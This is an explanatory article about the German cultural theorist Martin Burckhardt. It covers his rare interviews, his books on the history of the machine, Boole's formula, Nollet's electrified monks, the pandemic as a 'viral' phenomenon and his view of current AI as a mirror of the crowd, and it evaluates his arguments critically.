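# Martin Burckhardt's interviews on digitalization and AI in German media

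## Who Martin Burckhardt is and where the interviews appeared

Martin Burckhardt (born in Fulda on 28 July 1957) is a German cultural theorist, author and audio artist. He writes about digitalization, the conversion of things and activities into data, and about the history of the machine, which he understands as a way of thinking that shapes a culture as well as a technical device. He has published books on these subjects since 1994. He has also written a novel and made radio plays and a browser game, and he runs a newsletter and podcast called Ex nihilo.

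Most of what Burckhardt has said publicly about digitalization and artificial intelligence comes from texts he wrote or programmes he produced. Interviews with him are rare. Two survive as text, both about the game, from English-language technology sites in spring 2012. No interview with a German radio station or newspaper has turned up yet, so his books, essays and talks are the main evidence for his views.

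### Radio, sound and the first essays

Burckhardt studied German, theatre and history in Cologne and has worked in Berlin as an author and audio artist since 1985, according to *Martin Burckhardt* (2003), a short biography from the Center for Art and Media (ZKM) in Karlsruhe. According to the introduction to Burckhardt's *In the Working Memory* by Hopkins Stanley, his English translator, Burckhardt wrote a master's thesis on the poet Walter Mehring and Dadaism, then a first radio play in which a group of Dadaists in an old people's home call for the death of modernity. Soon afterwards he was working in a recording studio with Johannes Schmölling, who had just left the electronic band Tangerine Dream. The studio was full of samplers, sequencers and rhythm machines, which Stanley identifies as the source of Burckhardt's interest in what a computer is.

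Besides the sound pieces, Burckhardt made one-hour radio documentaries on Disney World, medieval cathedrals and artificial intelligence. In Ex nihilo's *The Man of the Crowd*, a talk about AI, he recalls travelling across the United States in the late 1980s to interview the field's pioneers. One of them was Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot Eliza.

In the same talk, Burckhardt tells a story about public radio that helps to explain his later impatience with German institutions. With Schmölling and Wolfgang Bauernfeind, an editor at Berlin's public broadcaster, he taught an intensive seminar for actors and sound engineers at the city's art college, where the studio was already fully digital. Bauernfeind wanted the students to see how the professionals at the station worked. Burckhardt advised against it because he knew that the station's engineers would not touch their own multi-track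 machine. The visit went ahead, around 1992, and after a quarter of an hour a student whispered to him, "Tell me, Martin, are they serious?" This is Burckhardt's own recollection, told some thirty years later to make a point about resistance to new tools.

Burckhardt began his theoretical writing in journals. His first essay on the computer, "Digitale Metaphysik" (Digital Metaphysics), appeared in April 1988 in *Merkur*, a monthly for long essays on culture and politics. "Im Arbeitsspeicher" (In the Working Memory), on the rationalization of mental work, followed in January 1990. According to Stanley, Burckhardt said the editor had already asked several professors to write on the subject and all of them had declined. That November, *Merkur* published another of his essays, on the universal machine, which can carry out any computation for which it has a program.

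### A game and a novel

The game TwinKomplex went online in November 2011, in German and English. Burckhardt's company, Ludic Philosophy, built it in a disused airport building in Berlin. According to The Next Web's *Not a film, not a game, but a living novel* (2012), each player joins a secret service called the Decentral Intelligence Agency, takes a psychological test, and then works on a case with three strangers. The clues are video sequences, documents, audio messages, Facebook messages and links to websites, some real and some invented. The team has to connect them, and the story depends on how it does so. At the beginning of March 2012, the company added Hal 9001, a program that posed as one of the human players.

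The invented websites were convincing. The developers told Joystiq (2012), a video-game news site, that one of them, for a Swiss plastic surgery clinic, had received several genuine enquiries about implants. They also said the idea for the game came during a day at a cemetery, from the question of what would happen if a computer game took place in ordinary reality instead of a virtual world of orcs and elves.

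The novel *Score* (2015) takes up some of the same concerns in a more conventional form. According to the publisher's description, it is set in a near future where governments, money, violence, disease and pollution no longer exist. A company guarantees happiness for everybody, except in a "Zone" where people still fight to survive. The company, Nollet, shares its name with a French abbé who experimented with electricity in the eighteenth century and is a central figure in Burckhardt's non-fiction.

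### The books on the machine

Burckhardt has published more than a dozen books, on subjects that include the student movement of 1968 and the history of philosophy. These are the ones that bear on the machine and on digitalization:

- *Metamorphosen von Raum und Zeit* (Metamorphoses of Space and Time, 1994) is a history of perception. Two of its chapters first came out as essays in the social-science journal *Leviathan*.
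- *Vom Geist der Maschine* (On the Spirit of the Machine, 1999) is a history of cultural upheavals, with a chapter on Abbé Nollet's experiments with the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge. ZKM confirms the dates of both these books.
- *Digitale Renaissance* (2014) has the subtitle "Manifesto for a New World".
- *Alles und Nichts* (All and Nothing), written with Dirk Höfer, deals with Boole's formula, x = xⁿ, which is true of ordinary numbers for every n only when x is 0 or 1. The bookseller's entry for Matthes & Seitz Berlin's *Alles und Nichts* (2015) gives 1 October 2015 as the publication date. The English edition, Burckhardt and Hofer's *All and Nothing* (2017), followed two years later.
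- *Philosophie der Maschine* (Philosophy of the Machine, 2018) sets out the theory at full length, in 360 pages. Some bibliographies have 2017, but Preisker and Raskin (2019), in *Rezension zu Thomas Patrick Pringle, Gertrud Koch, Bernard Stiegler*, a joint review of two books on the machine, give 2018.
- *Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung* (A Short History of Digitalization) tells the story for general readers, in seventeen chapters and an epilogue set in 2046. The foreword to Burckhardt's *Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung* bears the date autumn 2018.
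- *Going Viral!* reads the Covid-19 pandemic as the "evil twin of the network society", in the words of the publisher's page for Burckhardt's *Going Viral!* (2021). It went on sale on 15 March 2021.
- *Über dem Luftmeer* (Above the Sea of Air, 2023) is about discontent in modernity. The publisher's page for Burckhardt's *Above the Sea of Air* (2023) promises the discovery of the vacuum, Haitian voodoo, Charles Babbage's calculating machine and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

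The title page of Burckhardt's *Über dem Luftmeer* labels it "Psychologie der Maschine I". It is the first book in the series Psychology of the Machine, which has five books according to Stanley's introduction to *Alien Logic*, a lecture Burckhardt gave after *Philosophie der Maschine* came out. Stanley groups Burckhardt's first four major works under the heading "Philosophy of the Machine", which is easy to confuse with the single book of that name.

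### German culture radio and the feuilleton

An author of this sort would normally meet the German public in two places, the culture programmes of public radio and the feuilleton.

Deutschlandfunk Kultur is a national station for culture and debate run by Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster funded mainly by a compulsory household fee. The nearest British equivalent is BBC Radio 4. In the interview *Deutschlandradio in der neuen digitalen Radiowelt*, Willi Steul, then Deutschlandradio's director, described the audience as the "especially interested" and insisted that programmes must be intelligible to everybody, not pitched at people "beyond the doctorate". SWR (Südwestrundfunk) is the regional public broadcaster for Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate in the south-west. Its culture channel was long known as SWR2.

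The feuilleton is the culture section of a German-language newspaper. Like an English arts section, it carries reviews of books, theatre and music, but philosophers, historians and novelists also use it to argue about politics and technology, often at length. The radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur has a slot called Politisches Feuilleton, which ran two pieces by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff in 2025, one on artificial intelligence and fascism and the other on the "digital coup" in the United States.

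Mühlhoff's *Media Coverage of My Work* classifies both pieces as contributions and a March 2025 conversation with the newspaper *Rheinische Post* as an interview. A catalogue entry that shows only a name, a station and a date can obscure that distinction, because a guest on German culture radio may be reading out a commentary, answering an interviewer or sitting on a panel. SWR2 Forum, for example, is a discussion programme. TU Darmstadt's *Pocast* (2023), a university notice about one edition on fears of apocalypse, lists a host and three guests, so each person had perhaps a quarter of the time.

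### Interviews Burckhardt gave

| Date | Outlet | Programme or series | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2012 | The Next Web | Single article based on a conversation with Burckhardt | TwinKomplex, about four months after its launch | Text |
| 1 April 2012 | Joystiq | The Joystiq Indie Pitch, a series on independent developers | TwinKomplex | Text; the answers come from the Ludic Philosophy team |

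Only the earlier of these, in The Next Web, is clearly an interview with Burckhardt. The reporter spoke to him and quotes him by name, mostly on storytelling. He says that an author wants to create a whole world but may tell only half of it, and he speaks of "stripping the authorship off its delusions of grandeur". Joystiq prints questions and answers without saying who answered. One reply mentions experience in film and radio and "a profound background in media theory", which fits Burckhardt very well. But someone else in the company could have written the rest, so it is safer to credit the answers to the team.

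Zeit Online ran an article on Burckhardt's TwinKomplex in January 2012, and the Berlin daily *taz* reviewed his *Score* in July 2015. The releases of his non-fiction books have so far produced reviews and publishers' notices rather than the interviews an author might be expected to give. For instance, Horchert (2019) reviewed Burckhardt's short history of digitalization together with a book by the internet critic Andrew Keen, and described the history as running from Abbé Nollet to Elon Musk.

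Burckhardt may still have given German interviews. He worked in Berlin radio for years, several of his books suited a general audience, and German public broadcasters take many recordings offline after a time. The archives of Deutschlandfunk Kultur and SWR are the obvious places to look, particularly for the autumn of 2018 and the spring of 2021.

### Conversations Burckhardt led, and texts he wrote

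Robert Skidelsky's *Interview with Martin Burckhardt* (2024), which comes up quickly in a search for interviews, announces an interview that Burckhardt conducted with Skidelsky about Skidelsky's own book, *The Machine Age*. Skidelsky, the British economic historian, posted the announcement on 9 May 2024. The recording is on Ex nihilo and was made to present Skidelsky's views on machines, not Burckhardt's.

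A forum post announcing the newsletter *Ex nihilo* promised a bilingual publication with audio chapters from *Philosophie der Maschine* and talks with "like-minded authors and thinkers". Audible lists six such talks between 11 January and 27 March 2026, totalling a little over seven hours. The guests included the caste scholar Suraj Yengde, the economist Bernd Raffelhüschen and Zion Lights, a former spokeswoman for Extinction Rebellion who now campaigns for nuclear power. The listing for the German-language podcast, Burckhardt's *Deutsch*, shows another talk on 2 June, with the Viennese psychiatrist Raphael Bonelli.

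Few of these talks are about computers. The notices for the six episodes from early 2026 mention AI only once, when the text on Carsten Lotz, a theologian who became a McKinsey consultant, says that advances in AI may bring a new economic crisis. The notices are some evidence of Burckhardt's own concerns, since they frame each guest's subject in terms of them. What the guests say doesn't necessarily reflect his views, and even his agreement with a guest in conversation is weak evidence of what he would have written.

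Burckhardt also wrote many essays, lectures and broadcasts himself, and these are much more useful. They run from a 1988 essay in *Merkur* to *The Man of the Crowd*, which Audible dates to 14 November 2025, and "Vom Schlaf der Vernunft" (On the Sleep of Reason), a lecture at the university of applied sciences in Lucerne, posted on 28 January 2026. Some are books in another form, such as *Philosophy of the Machine 12*, a 55-minute audio version of one chapter. Stanley reads it, and Burckhardt did the sound design. The text is the book's, in translation, though it may sound like a radio programme.

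Stanley and Burckhardt's *Post Mortem II* is the closest thing on Ex nihilo to an interview with Burckhardt. It is a brief conversation about the early chapters of his short history of digitalization. But Stanley translates the books with him and the two publish the result together, so it is closer to an author's commentary than to an interview by an outsider with reason to press him.

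## What Burckhardt means by the machine and by digitalization

The best record of Burckhardt explaining his theory aloud is *Alien Logic*, a lecture he gave on 11 May 2021 at the IWM, a research institute in Vienna where he was a fellow. It covers the machine, the unconscious and Boole's formula, so it is the fairest comparison with his books. He and Stanley translated it for Ex nihilo, so the English text may be more polished than what the audience heard. The two surviving interviews from 2012 are little help with the theory because both are about the game TwinKomplex.

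### Machine and tool

The lecture starts with a child's question about what a computer is. A tool has a purpose, and Burckhardt finds that a computer has too many. It can work as a typewriter, file a tax return, or track a whale or a Mars rover, and the list has no natural end. He concludes that a computer is closer to a workshop, where people make tools, than to a tool. He calls a tool a *forma formata*, a finished form, and a machine a *forma formans*, a form that produces other forms.

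By this definition a washing machine is a tool, since it does one job. The alphabet is a machine, and so is the gearwork of the Middle Ages, which drove mills, town clocks and the moving figures on cathedral fronts. A machine need not be a physical device. Burckhardt's example is an algorithm that has processed countless photographs of cats and can now recognize a cat. The computer is the machine of the present, but he calls the medieval gearwork a "universal machine" too. This is a very loose use of the term, since no mill or clock can run whatever program it is given.

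Burckhardt makes the same case more plainly in the foreword to the short history, where he says the greatest error is to think of the computer as a tool one can have in one's grip, like a hammer. He calls it a "geistige Kathedrale" (cathedral of the mind) that took shape over several centuries, and hopes readers will stop seeing digitalization as a cold demon. His tone is less calm in an extract from *Die Fremde in uns* (The Stranger in Us) published by Matthes & Seitz Berlin, where the machine marks a line beyond which the world of androids and the undead begins.

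In the lecture, Burckhardt repeats the point about the hammer and uses it against the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who held that every tool moves some human capacity outside the body. On that view, a hammer is a stronger fist and a computer is an outsourced brain. Burckhardt objects that some inventions have no natural counterpart. Nothing in nature, for instance, earns interest as money does.

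Burckhardt has a second definition, which doesn't quite fit the first. He translates the Greek *mechané* as cunning, a deception of nature, and calls the machine "that which isn't nature". Preisker and Raskin note that *Philosophie der Maschine* keeps to this derivation throughout, which surprised them in a book of 425 loosely linked aphorisms. But this definition covers almost everything people do, including cookery and marriage law. It also covers the hammer, which Burckhardt needs as a contrast to the machine.

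### The god on the crane

The oldest physical object Burckhardt can connect with the word "machine" is a crane that Greek theatres of the fifth century BC used to bring a god onto the stage, often to settle a plot that the human characters could not. The Latin name for such a rescue is *deus ex machina*, the god from the machine. According to the bookseller BookBeat's page for *Philosophie der Maschine*, the book starts from the riddle of this crane and then follows God through later roles as a clockmaker and a programmer.

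The crane fits Burckhardt's argument because the audience watches the god and forgets the apparatus. In the lecture he tells a similar story about bronze. Around 1500 BC, a Cretan sculptor shapes a Zeus in wax, coats it in plaster and heats it until the wax runs out. Metalworkers pour molten metal into the hollow and make a god that will outlive them. They then face an awkward question: "How can you believe in a god that you created yourself?" Burckhardt answers that they credit a higher authority with their knowledge, and the technique is forgotten.

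He thinks philosophy did the same with the alphabet. The sophist Thrasymachus, still proud of the craft, had his name spelled out letter by letter on his tombstone. A generation later, Plato wrote about eternal truths as though they did not depend on writing. This is why Burckhardt calls the machine the unconscious of philosophy. Preisker and Raskin quote the question behind the book: how could the machine become the central metaphor for reason and yet remain a blind spot of philosophy? Burckhardt replies that philosophy denies the conditions of its own origin.

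Burckhardt uses "thinking without a thinker" to describe a way of thinking that people practise before anybody has set it out. Gearwork spread in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and he connects it with the division of labour, a money economy and a new regard for punctuality. Yet histories of philosophy usually begin the mechanical age with Descartes, in the seventeenth century. Burckhardt says that either the machine had no thinker for some four hundred years or Descartes was very late. He showed a similar distrust of the grand author in his 2012 interview with The Next Web, but he was talking about how to tell a story in a game.

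The book limits its claim to philosophy, but the lecture makes digitalization the unconscious of a whole society. Burckhardt calls this a "psychotope". *Blackbox Psychotope* (Burckhardt, 2024), an essay for the magazine *Lettre International*, opens by acknowledging Kant's warning that coining words is a "childish effort". Freud traces everything back to the same family drama, but a psychotope has a history, because Burckhardt expects people's hidden desires to change when the machine changes.

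Burckhardt's best illustration is a story from the medieval monk Caesarius of Heisterbach, in which the hands of a dead moneylender, Jutta von Frechen, begin to count money whenever the priest stops praying. Burckhardt imagines a monk who admires the new clock as proof of God's greatness and wants the moneylender to burn. The monk doesn't see that the clock and the loan belong to the same order, in which time is money.

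The dates don't fit this story. Caesarius wrote around 1220, some decades before the first mechanical clocks, and people in Mesopotamia were lending at interest more than two thousand years before Christ. Burckhardt could answer that he means gearwork in general, including mills. But a mill doesn't measure time, and measuring time was the link to interest.

Burckhardt says that the medieval machine was totally forgotten and left no significant trace in what people wrote. But in the same lecture, his imaginary monk has heard of a famous scholar who turned God into a clockmaker. If silence about the machine is a sign of repression, and talk about it is a symptom, it's hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

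Preisker and Raskin also find that Burckhardt sometimes seems to treat machine and philosophy as equivalent, although he wants the machine to precede thought. They further object that he measures other ways of thinking by a European idea of philosophy, science and logic, and ignores exchange between cultures. The example of the bronze Zeus supports this second objection. Metalworkers in the Levant were casting by the lost-wax method in the fourth millennium BC, and the Indus cities had it well before 1500 BC. If the technique gave rise to Greek metaphysics, Burckhardt needs to explain why it didn't give rise to a similar metaphysics in those places.

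The two reviewers still liked the book's form, because the short aphorisms leave readers room to think for themselves. They thought the last chapter, "Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung", spoiled it by attempting a complete account. Burckhardt also gave that title to his book for general readers.

### Nollet's monks

Burckhardt's short history of digitalization opens with the claim that the internet began in 1746. He knows this sounds mad and has an imaginary reader say so.

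The claim rests on an experiment by Abbé Nollet, which Burckhardt presents as an extension of earlier work by Stephen Gray, an English dyer and amateur astronomer. Gray had found that the attraction of a rubbed glass tube would travel along a line, and in 1729 he could make gold leaf move at the far end of a wire. Nollet wanted to know how fast the effect travelled. He arranged monks in a large circle in a field in northern France, joined them with iron wire and touched a charged Leyden jar, so the monks both conducted the shock and showed when it arrived. People thought of electricity as a fine liquid, so he might have expected the shock to pass from one monk to the next. Instead they all twitched at the same moment, or at least with no delay the eye could see.

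From this Burckhardt argues that if electricity crosses a distance with no noticeable delay, somebody can press a finger here and make something happen many kilometres away. "Real time" rests on the same fact. Electrical signals do take time to travel, but people can take in only about thirty images a second, so they treat anything faster as simultaneous. Burckhardt admits that this isn't strictly correct as physics. He says that Nollet's monks differ from the transistors on a chip only in speed and size, and speaks of Nollet's "human processor". He adds that medieval scholars had already imagined an angel that could fly from Barcelona to Milan through a downpour and meet scarcely more than two raindrops.

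Burckhardt's figures are unreliable. He describes 600 monks in a circle about 600 metres across. Borchers, in *Zahlen, bitte! 200 literally electrified monks in the service of science*, gives 200 Carthusians and a circle of 1.5 kilometres, and histories of the experiment usually give about 200 monks. A circle 600 metres across is nearly 1.9 kilometres around, so Burckhardt has the size roughly right but triples the usual number of monks. He also says Nollet shocked a company of soldiers for the king before the monks, whereas Borchers says the soldiers came afterwards, when Louis XV had heard about the monks and wanted to see the experiment for himself.

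None of this affects the argument, which depends only on the shock seeming to arrive everywhere at once. Light covers 1.9 kilometres in about six millionths of a second, and one image at thirty a second lasts about five thousand times as long. Even if the shock travelled through the iron wire and the monks much more slowly than light, nobody standing in the field could have seen it move, whether there were two hundred men or six hundred. Burckhardt also puts the transistors of 1961 only 0.15 micrometres apart, a scale that manufacturers reached around 2000, but this mistake doesn't affect the argument either.

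The argument needs a link between instant transmission and digitalization, and it is weaker on this point. Telephone lines carried speech in real time for decades without digitizing it. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which also appears in the book, was a design for a digital computer made of gears. Nollet is therefore a plausible ancestor of the network, and Burckhardt's own sentence is about the internet, whereas the publisher's blurb dates the start of the whole digital age to 1746.

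In the lecture, Burckhardt doesn't mention Nollet and instead says in passing that digitization began "with the Unix epoch in 1970", the moment from which computers running the Unix operating system count time. He may mean that digitization originated in 1746 and began to spread worldwide in 1970, but he doesn't say so. Of his spoken statements on this history, this one differs most from the book.

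The short history also gives people a central role, although its story was supposed to do without a thinker. Burckhardt promises at the start to follow the spirit of the machine instead of telling the usual tale of heroes. Horchert (2019), in *Netz aus Paralleluniversen*, a review for the foreign-policy journal *Internationale Politik*, still found the heroes in it. The book grew partly out of a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* series on the "creators of computer worlds". Horchert writes that Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing, Steve Jobs and the rest *are* the history, and that new things came about because somebody had a problem or a wish.

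Horchert found the book clever and knowledgeable, if hard going in places, and quotes a sentence on how adding aluminium, arsenic or boron to silicon leaves a "hole" where an electron should be. The sentence is partly wrong, since arsenic adds an electron. Her main complaint, about this book and Andrew Keen's, is that both authors write about elites and pioneers and lose sight of the many different people who use the technology. The criticism is fair, because the book's foreword calls digitalization a project of humanity.

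### Boole's formula

Burckhardt uses Nollet's experiment to explain the speed of the digital world. He explains its signs through the work of George Boole, a nineteenth-century English mathematician who wanted to do logic with algebra.

In Boole's system a letter can stand for an act of selection. If *x* means selecting all the sheep and *y* means selecting all the white things, then *xy*, one selection after the other, gives the white sheep. Selecting the sheep twice gives the same sheep, so *xx* = *x*. The symbol 1 stands for everything and 0 for nothing.

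Ordinary numbers mostly break this rule:

| x | x² | x³ | x¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |

Only 0 and 1 come out unchanged every time. (Minus one survives the odd powers and fails the even ones.)

Boole wrote the rule in two forms. In *The Mathematical Analysis of Logic* (1847) he gave it as *xⁿ* = *x* and named it the index law. In *The Laws of Thought* (1854) he gave it as *x*² = *x* and rejected higher powers in a footnote. He argued that *x*³ = *x* has no meaning in logic, because factorizing it produces the term 1 + *x*, and nobody can add a class of things to everything there is. Burckhardt's *x* = *xⁿ* is therefore the 1847 law, but the publisher's text for Burckhardt and Hofer's book ties it to 1854, when Boole preferred the square. The formula still holds, since the higher powers follow from the square by simple algebra.

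The lecture's simplification of the history matters more. Burckhardt says that Boole asked himself what zero and one have in common, but Boole began with selections and then noticed that 0 and 1 were the only numbers that obey the same law. By starting with the numbers, Burckhardt leaves out the sheep example and therefore what the formula means.

Amy Ackerberg-Hastings, a historian of mathematics education, made a related complaint when she reviewed Burckhardt and Hofer for the Mathematical Association of America in 2018. She found that they treat Boolean algebra mainly as people use it now and mention Claude Shannon, Gottlob Frege and others as little more than names. Shannon deserves more attention because he showed, in the late 1930s, that Boole's algebra, in which 1 meant everything, also describes electrical switches that are either on or off.

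### From the formula to unlimited copies

Burckhardt and Hofer take 0 and 1 to mean absence and presence instead of amounts. Digitizing something turns it into these two signs. According to the description of the German edition from Matthes & Seitz Berlin, anything that can be digitized no longer exists as a single object, because anyone can multiply it at will. On this account, the upload has more effect than the original because it is available everywhere and at all times, and reality, which people always think of in the singular, shrinks to a remnant.

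In the lecture, Burckhardt sums this up by translating the formula as "I am a population of myself, a multiplicity, a threat of proliferation." He grants that this may not be true of him as a natural person, but says that every digitized object can proliferate at the speed of light.

Boole's formula is about selecting, not copying. The *n* in *xⁿ* counts how often someone repeats a selection, and under his law the repetition changes nothing. Selecting the sheep ten times doesn't make the flock any bigger. A second flock would require addition, but in Boole's system *x* + *x* has no meaning unless *x* is empty. The obvious formula for proliferation is 2ⁿ, since a file that doubles ten times becomes 1,024 files, but Boole's law rules out the number 2.

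A defender of Burckhardt could say that he meant the sameness of digital copies rather than their number. A digital copy is identical to its original, and so is a copy of that copy, so the formula fits in the sense that after *n* successive copies you still have *x*. This works because a circuit that allows only two states treats a slightly weak 1 as a 1 and outputs a clean one, which keeps errors from building up as they do when magnetic tape is copied repeatedly. Burckhardt had worked among samplers in the 1980s and would have heard this difference himself.

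This saves part of the argument, because it explains why copying does not damage a digital object. But the number of copies comes from cheap storage and fast networks, which Boole's algebra does not explain. Perfect copying also does not depend on 0 and 1. A scribe who gets every letter right can copy a text without loss, using an alphabet of more than twenty signs. This is possible because the signs are separate, with nothing in between. Burckhardt already had a theory of the alphabet, and it would have been a safer basis for his account of the world of copies than *x* = *xⁿ*.

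Ackerberg-Hastings didn't object to this step. She found the book's remarks interesting and thought they would appeal to anyone who likes a late conversation in a pub with a world-weary friend. But she found the book as a whole "long on complaints and short on solutions", and didn't think it became the "theology for the digital world" that the back cover promises. Burckhardt has kept the formula, which the publisher's text for his *Going Viral!* calls the original formula of everything digital and treats as the engine of a new order.

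## What Burckhardt says about social media and AI

In *Alien Politics*, a lecture at the art academy in Nuremberg in 2004, when Facebook was just starting, Burckhardt argued that there is no public space unless somebody simulates it. He meant that people produce a public with the media they have, and that it doesn't simply exist like a market square. In a foreword he added later, he recalls watching a new kind of community form in an online forum for game developers. It encouraged both the higher and the lower sides of human nature, all the more because users could hide behind "a digital cloak of invisibility".

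The lecture returns to Nollet's monks, this time with the usual number of 200. They all felt the same shock together, and Burckhardt sees them as the beginning of the modern mass audience. Once the church no longer stood at the centre of the village, he argues, the media took over some of its work, such as dispensing justice and hearing confessions. Television gave its scattered viewers a shared excitement. Online, people can also create this excitement for themselves by staging as many avatars and identities as they like, and Burckhardt calls himself "my own Big Brother". That describes a social media profile rather well for 2004, but the people in this lecture only react together and don't yet pass anything on to one another.

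The publisher's page for Burckhardt's *Going Viral!* describes his earlier book *Alles und Nichts* as a meditation on symbolic virality, the power of signs to spread by copying. Burckhardt traces this spread to Boole's formula. *Alles und Nichts* holds that an upload has more effect than its original. If so, a selfie counts for more than the face, since it can attract attention in many places at once without the person doing anything.

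*Going Viral!* more bluntly calls what people get out of attention "narcissistic surplus value", borrowing Marx's term for what an employer gains from labour beyond the wages. Burckhardt thinks that networked people grew increasingly self-absorbed while the network made them increasingly alike. One of his examples, a "viral MeToo conformism", is poor because people who posted under that hashtag used the same two words but reported different events and offenders.

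### The pandemic as evil twin

The introduction to *Going Viral!* argues that society itself has become viral. Burckhardt claims that the great shocks of recent decades all had a viral structure. The Berlin Wall fell because a member of the East German Politburo bungled a sentence, which Burckhardt calls a superspreader event. The dotcom boom spread excitement about shares. On 11 September 2001, the symbol of a world power collapsed before a worldwide audience. In the financial crisis, many people who dealt in credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's failure to pay) knew there was something fraudulent about the business but carried on as long as "the music played".

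Burckhardt's next example in the series is Covid-19. He argues that although nobody made the virus, it could become a pandemic only because it travelled as a stowaway along global supply chains and passenger routes. This is his answer to an objection he expects, that Covid-19 is decisively different because it was a real biological threat to life. He calls the pandemic the evil twin of a society that had adopted "going viral" as its motto, because the infection spread through that society's own connections.

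His imagined sceptic then asks how a sign can behave like a virus. Burckhardt says a computer virus would be a sufficient answer, but he also names Boole's formula as the original form of digital virality. He concludes that the network society, which he dates from the early 1970s, was viral long before the coronavirus, and that the disease is only its symptom.

Burckhardt criticizes postmodern philosophy, or at least its popular version, in which people occupy themselves with language games and signs they can control, and ignore reality. He compares its followers to the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down. The virus, he says, makes them look down. It hangs in the air as an aerosol, and its spread depends on how moistly someone pronounces a sentence, not on whether the sentence is politically correct.

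Burckhardt also thinks the pandemic helped the network society emerge. His main example is schools. Before the crisis they had talked about diversity and openness to the world, but when they had to teach remotely they turned out to be backward and had little to offer except the slogan "Homeschooling!" He promises two future scenarios near the end of the book, first a dystopia and then a utopia.

### What the likeness to a virus explains

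Comparing a post to a disease can explain a good deal if the comparison includes the rate of spread. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. For a post, R would be the average number of new sharers each sharer brings in. If one person starts, round *n* has Rⁿ sharers on average. With R at 1.5, the tenth round has about 58 sharers. With R at 0.9, it has an average of about 0.35, so the post is dying out.

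A small difference in how readily people share can therefore decide whether a post disappears or reaches everybody. This would explain why some posts go viral, and it would lead to useful questions about what raises R, such as whether a ranking system that favours angry posts does so. Burckhardt doesn't use this explanation. Boole's formula contains no rate of spread. It applies equally to a holiday video with four viewers and one with forty million, so it can't explain why only one of them went viral.

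Some of Burckhardt's examples aren't contagion in this sense. Millions of people saw the towers fall because television stations showed it, and the Politburo member made his slip at a press conference on live television. A broadcast can reach as many people as an epidemic without anyone passing it on, but it needs a powerful sender. Calling both "viral" obscures this difference, which also matters on social media, where a post may owe its reach to a single account with fifty million followers.

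Burckhardt's point about the stowaway is better because he gives a cause. Aircraft did carry the coronavirus around the world. But germs followed trade routes long before computers, as the plague did on its way to Europe in the 1340s. He has therefore connected the pandemic with trade and travel, which few people would dispute, but not with posts and hashtags.

Other theorists have had trouble with the same metaphor. *Kommunikative Ansteckung*, a text from TU Dresden on contagion in communication, describes the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard's ideas about viruses as vague and associative. Baudrillard was thinking partly of resistance from inside a dominant system, and an autoimmune disease would in some respects be a better comparison for that. Burckhardt half makes this correction himself when he writes that, strictly speaking, the danger of Covid-19 comes from an overreaction of our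 own immune system and not from outside violence. That fits his picture of a society that brings on its own crises, but it means that infection was the wrong model. "Viral" describes well how these events felt to people at the time, but Burckhardt gives little reason to treat it as more than that.

### The man of the crowd

Neither of the two interviews from 2012 is about AI. The closest they come is Hal 9001, the program that posed as a player in TwinKomplex more than ten years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Burckhardt's remarks about current AI systems all come from Ex nihilo, in an introduction to a conversation with the sociologist Elena Esposito (26 August 2024), the notice for *Post Mortem II* (10 October 2025), and the lecture *The Man of the Crowd* (14 November 2025). His 2021 remarks in Vienna about an algorithm that recognizes cats concern an older kind of software.

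The lecture, on Ex nihilo, contains his fullest account. Its title comes from Edgar Allan Poe's 1840 story "The Man of the Crowd". The narrator sits in a London café and sorts passers-by into types, like a statistician, until he notices an old man who fits none of them. He follows the old man and discovers that he cannot bear to be alone and always goes where other people are. Burckhardt says that when somebody types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, this man of the crowd replies. He also calls him "our stochastic self", since the program finds patterns in what many people have written and combines them.

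Burckhardt therefore prefers the term "pseudo-intelligence". He sees the machine as a mirror that shows people a "literally" mediocre version of themselves, though he concedes that its output may look more intelligent than the work of whole cohorts of undergraduates. In the notice for *Post Mortem II* on *Ex nihilo*, he and Stanley suggest another name, "Reflective Intelligence". Poe's old man is an odd choice for this purpose, though, because he attracts attention as the one person in the crowd whom the narrator can't classify.

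Burckhardt explains why people nevertheless see a mind in the machine with a story he heard from Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that Eliza was only a simple program. If she typed that she felt bad, it turned her statement into a question. Yet Weizenbaum found her typing to it constantly, as if to a psychotherapist. (In the version Weizenbaum published in 1976, she asked him to leave the room.) Burckhardt calls this transference, Freud's term for patients directing feelings about somebody else towards their analyst. He thinks experts do it too, and mentions the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who "dreams of a superintelligence".

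This explains the secretary's behaviour well, but it can't be used to judge whether a later program is intelligent, because people can project their feelings onto something just as easily whether it is clever or stupid.

Burckhardt is equally impatient with people who want nothing to do with machines. In *Die Fremde in uns*, he writes that people live peacefully with familiar devices, but the relationship becomes precarious as machines come closer. They may then try a digital detox or appeal to an authentic self that would appear if somebody pulled the plug. That passage is about machines in general, but in the lecture he applies the same diagnosis to AI. He argues that AI seems like an alien because most people have taken part in digitalization only as consumers who press buttons.

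Burckhardt is enthusiastic about using AI tools himself. His team uses the image generator Dall-E, Google's video generator Veo and its own software to turn essays and conversations into visual metaphors. He hopes that AI will do as much for culture as the Renaissance did. He also compares its possible political consequences to those of medieval gearwork, whose arrival he thinks caused a crisis of faith.

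### Will the computer replace the human?

*Explore every episode of the podcast Ex nihilo*, a podcast directory's list of episodes, includes Burckhardt's introduction to the Esposito conversation. Esposito teaches sociology at Bielefeld and Bologna. As a young woman she was a consultant to a large computer company that supplied tools to the games industry. Burckhardt thinks this work protected her from the common mistake of imagining an artificial intelligence where there were only the laws of probability, because she had met programmers and knew how they worked.

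Burckhardt says the conversation was a pleasure because they didn't waste it on phantasms such as "Will the computer replace the human?" In his writing, a phantasm is a fantasy that people mistake for reality. People who ask this question assume there is a second mind that could take the human's place, and he thinks they have imagined it. He credits Esposito with the better question of what it means for a society to communicate with machines it can't understand.

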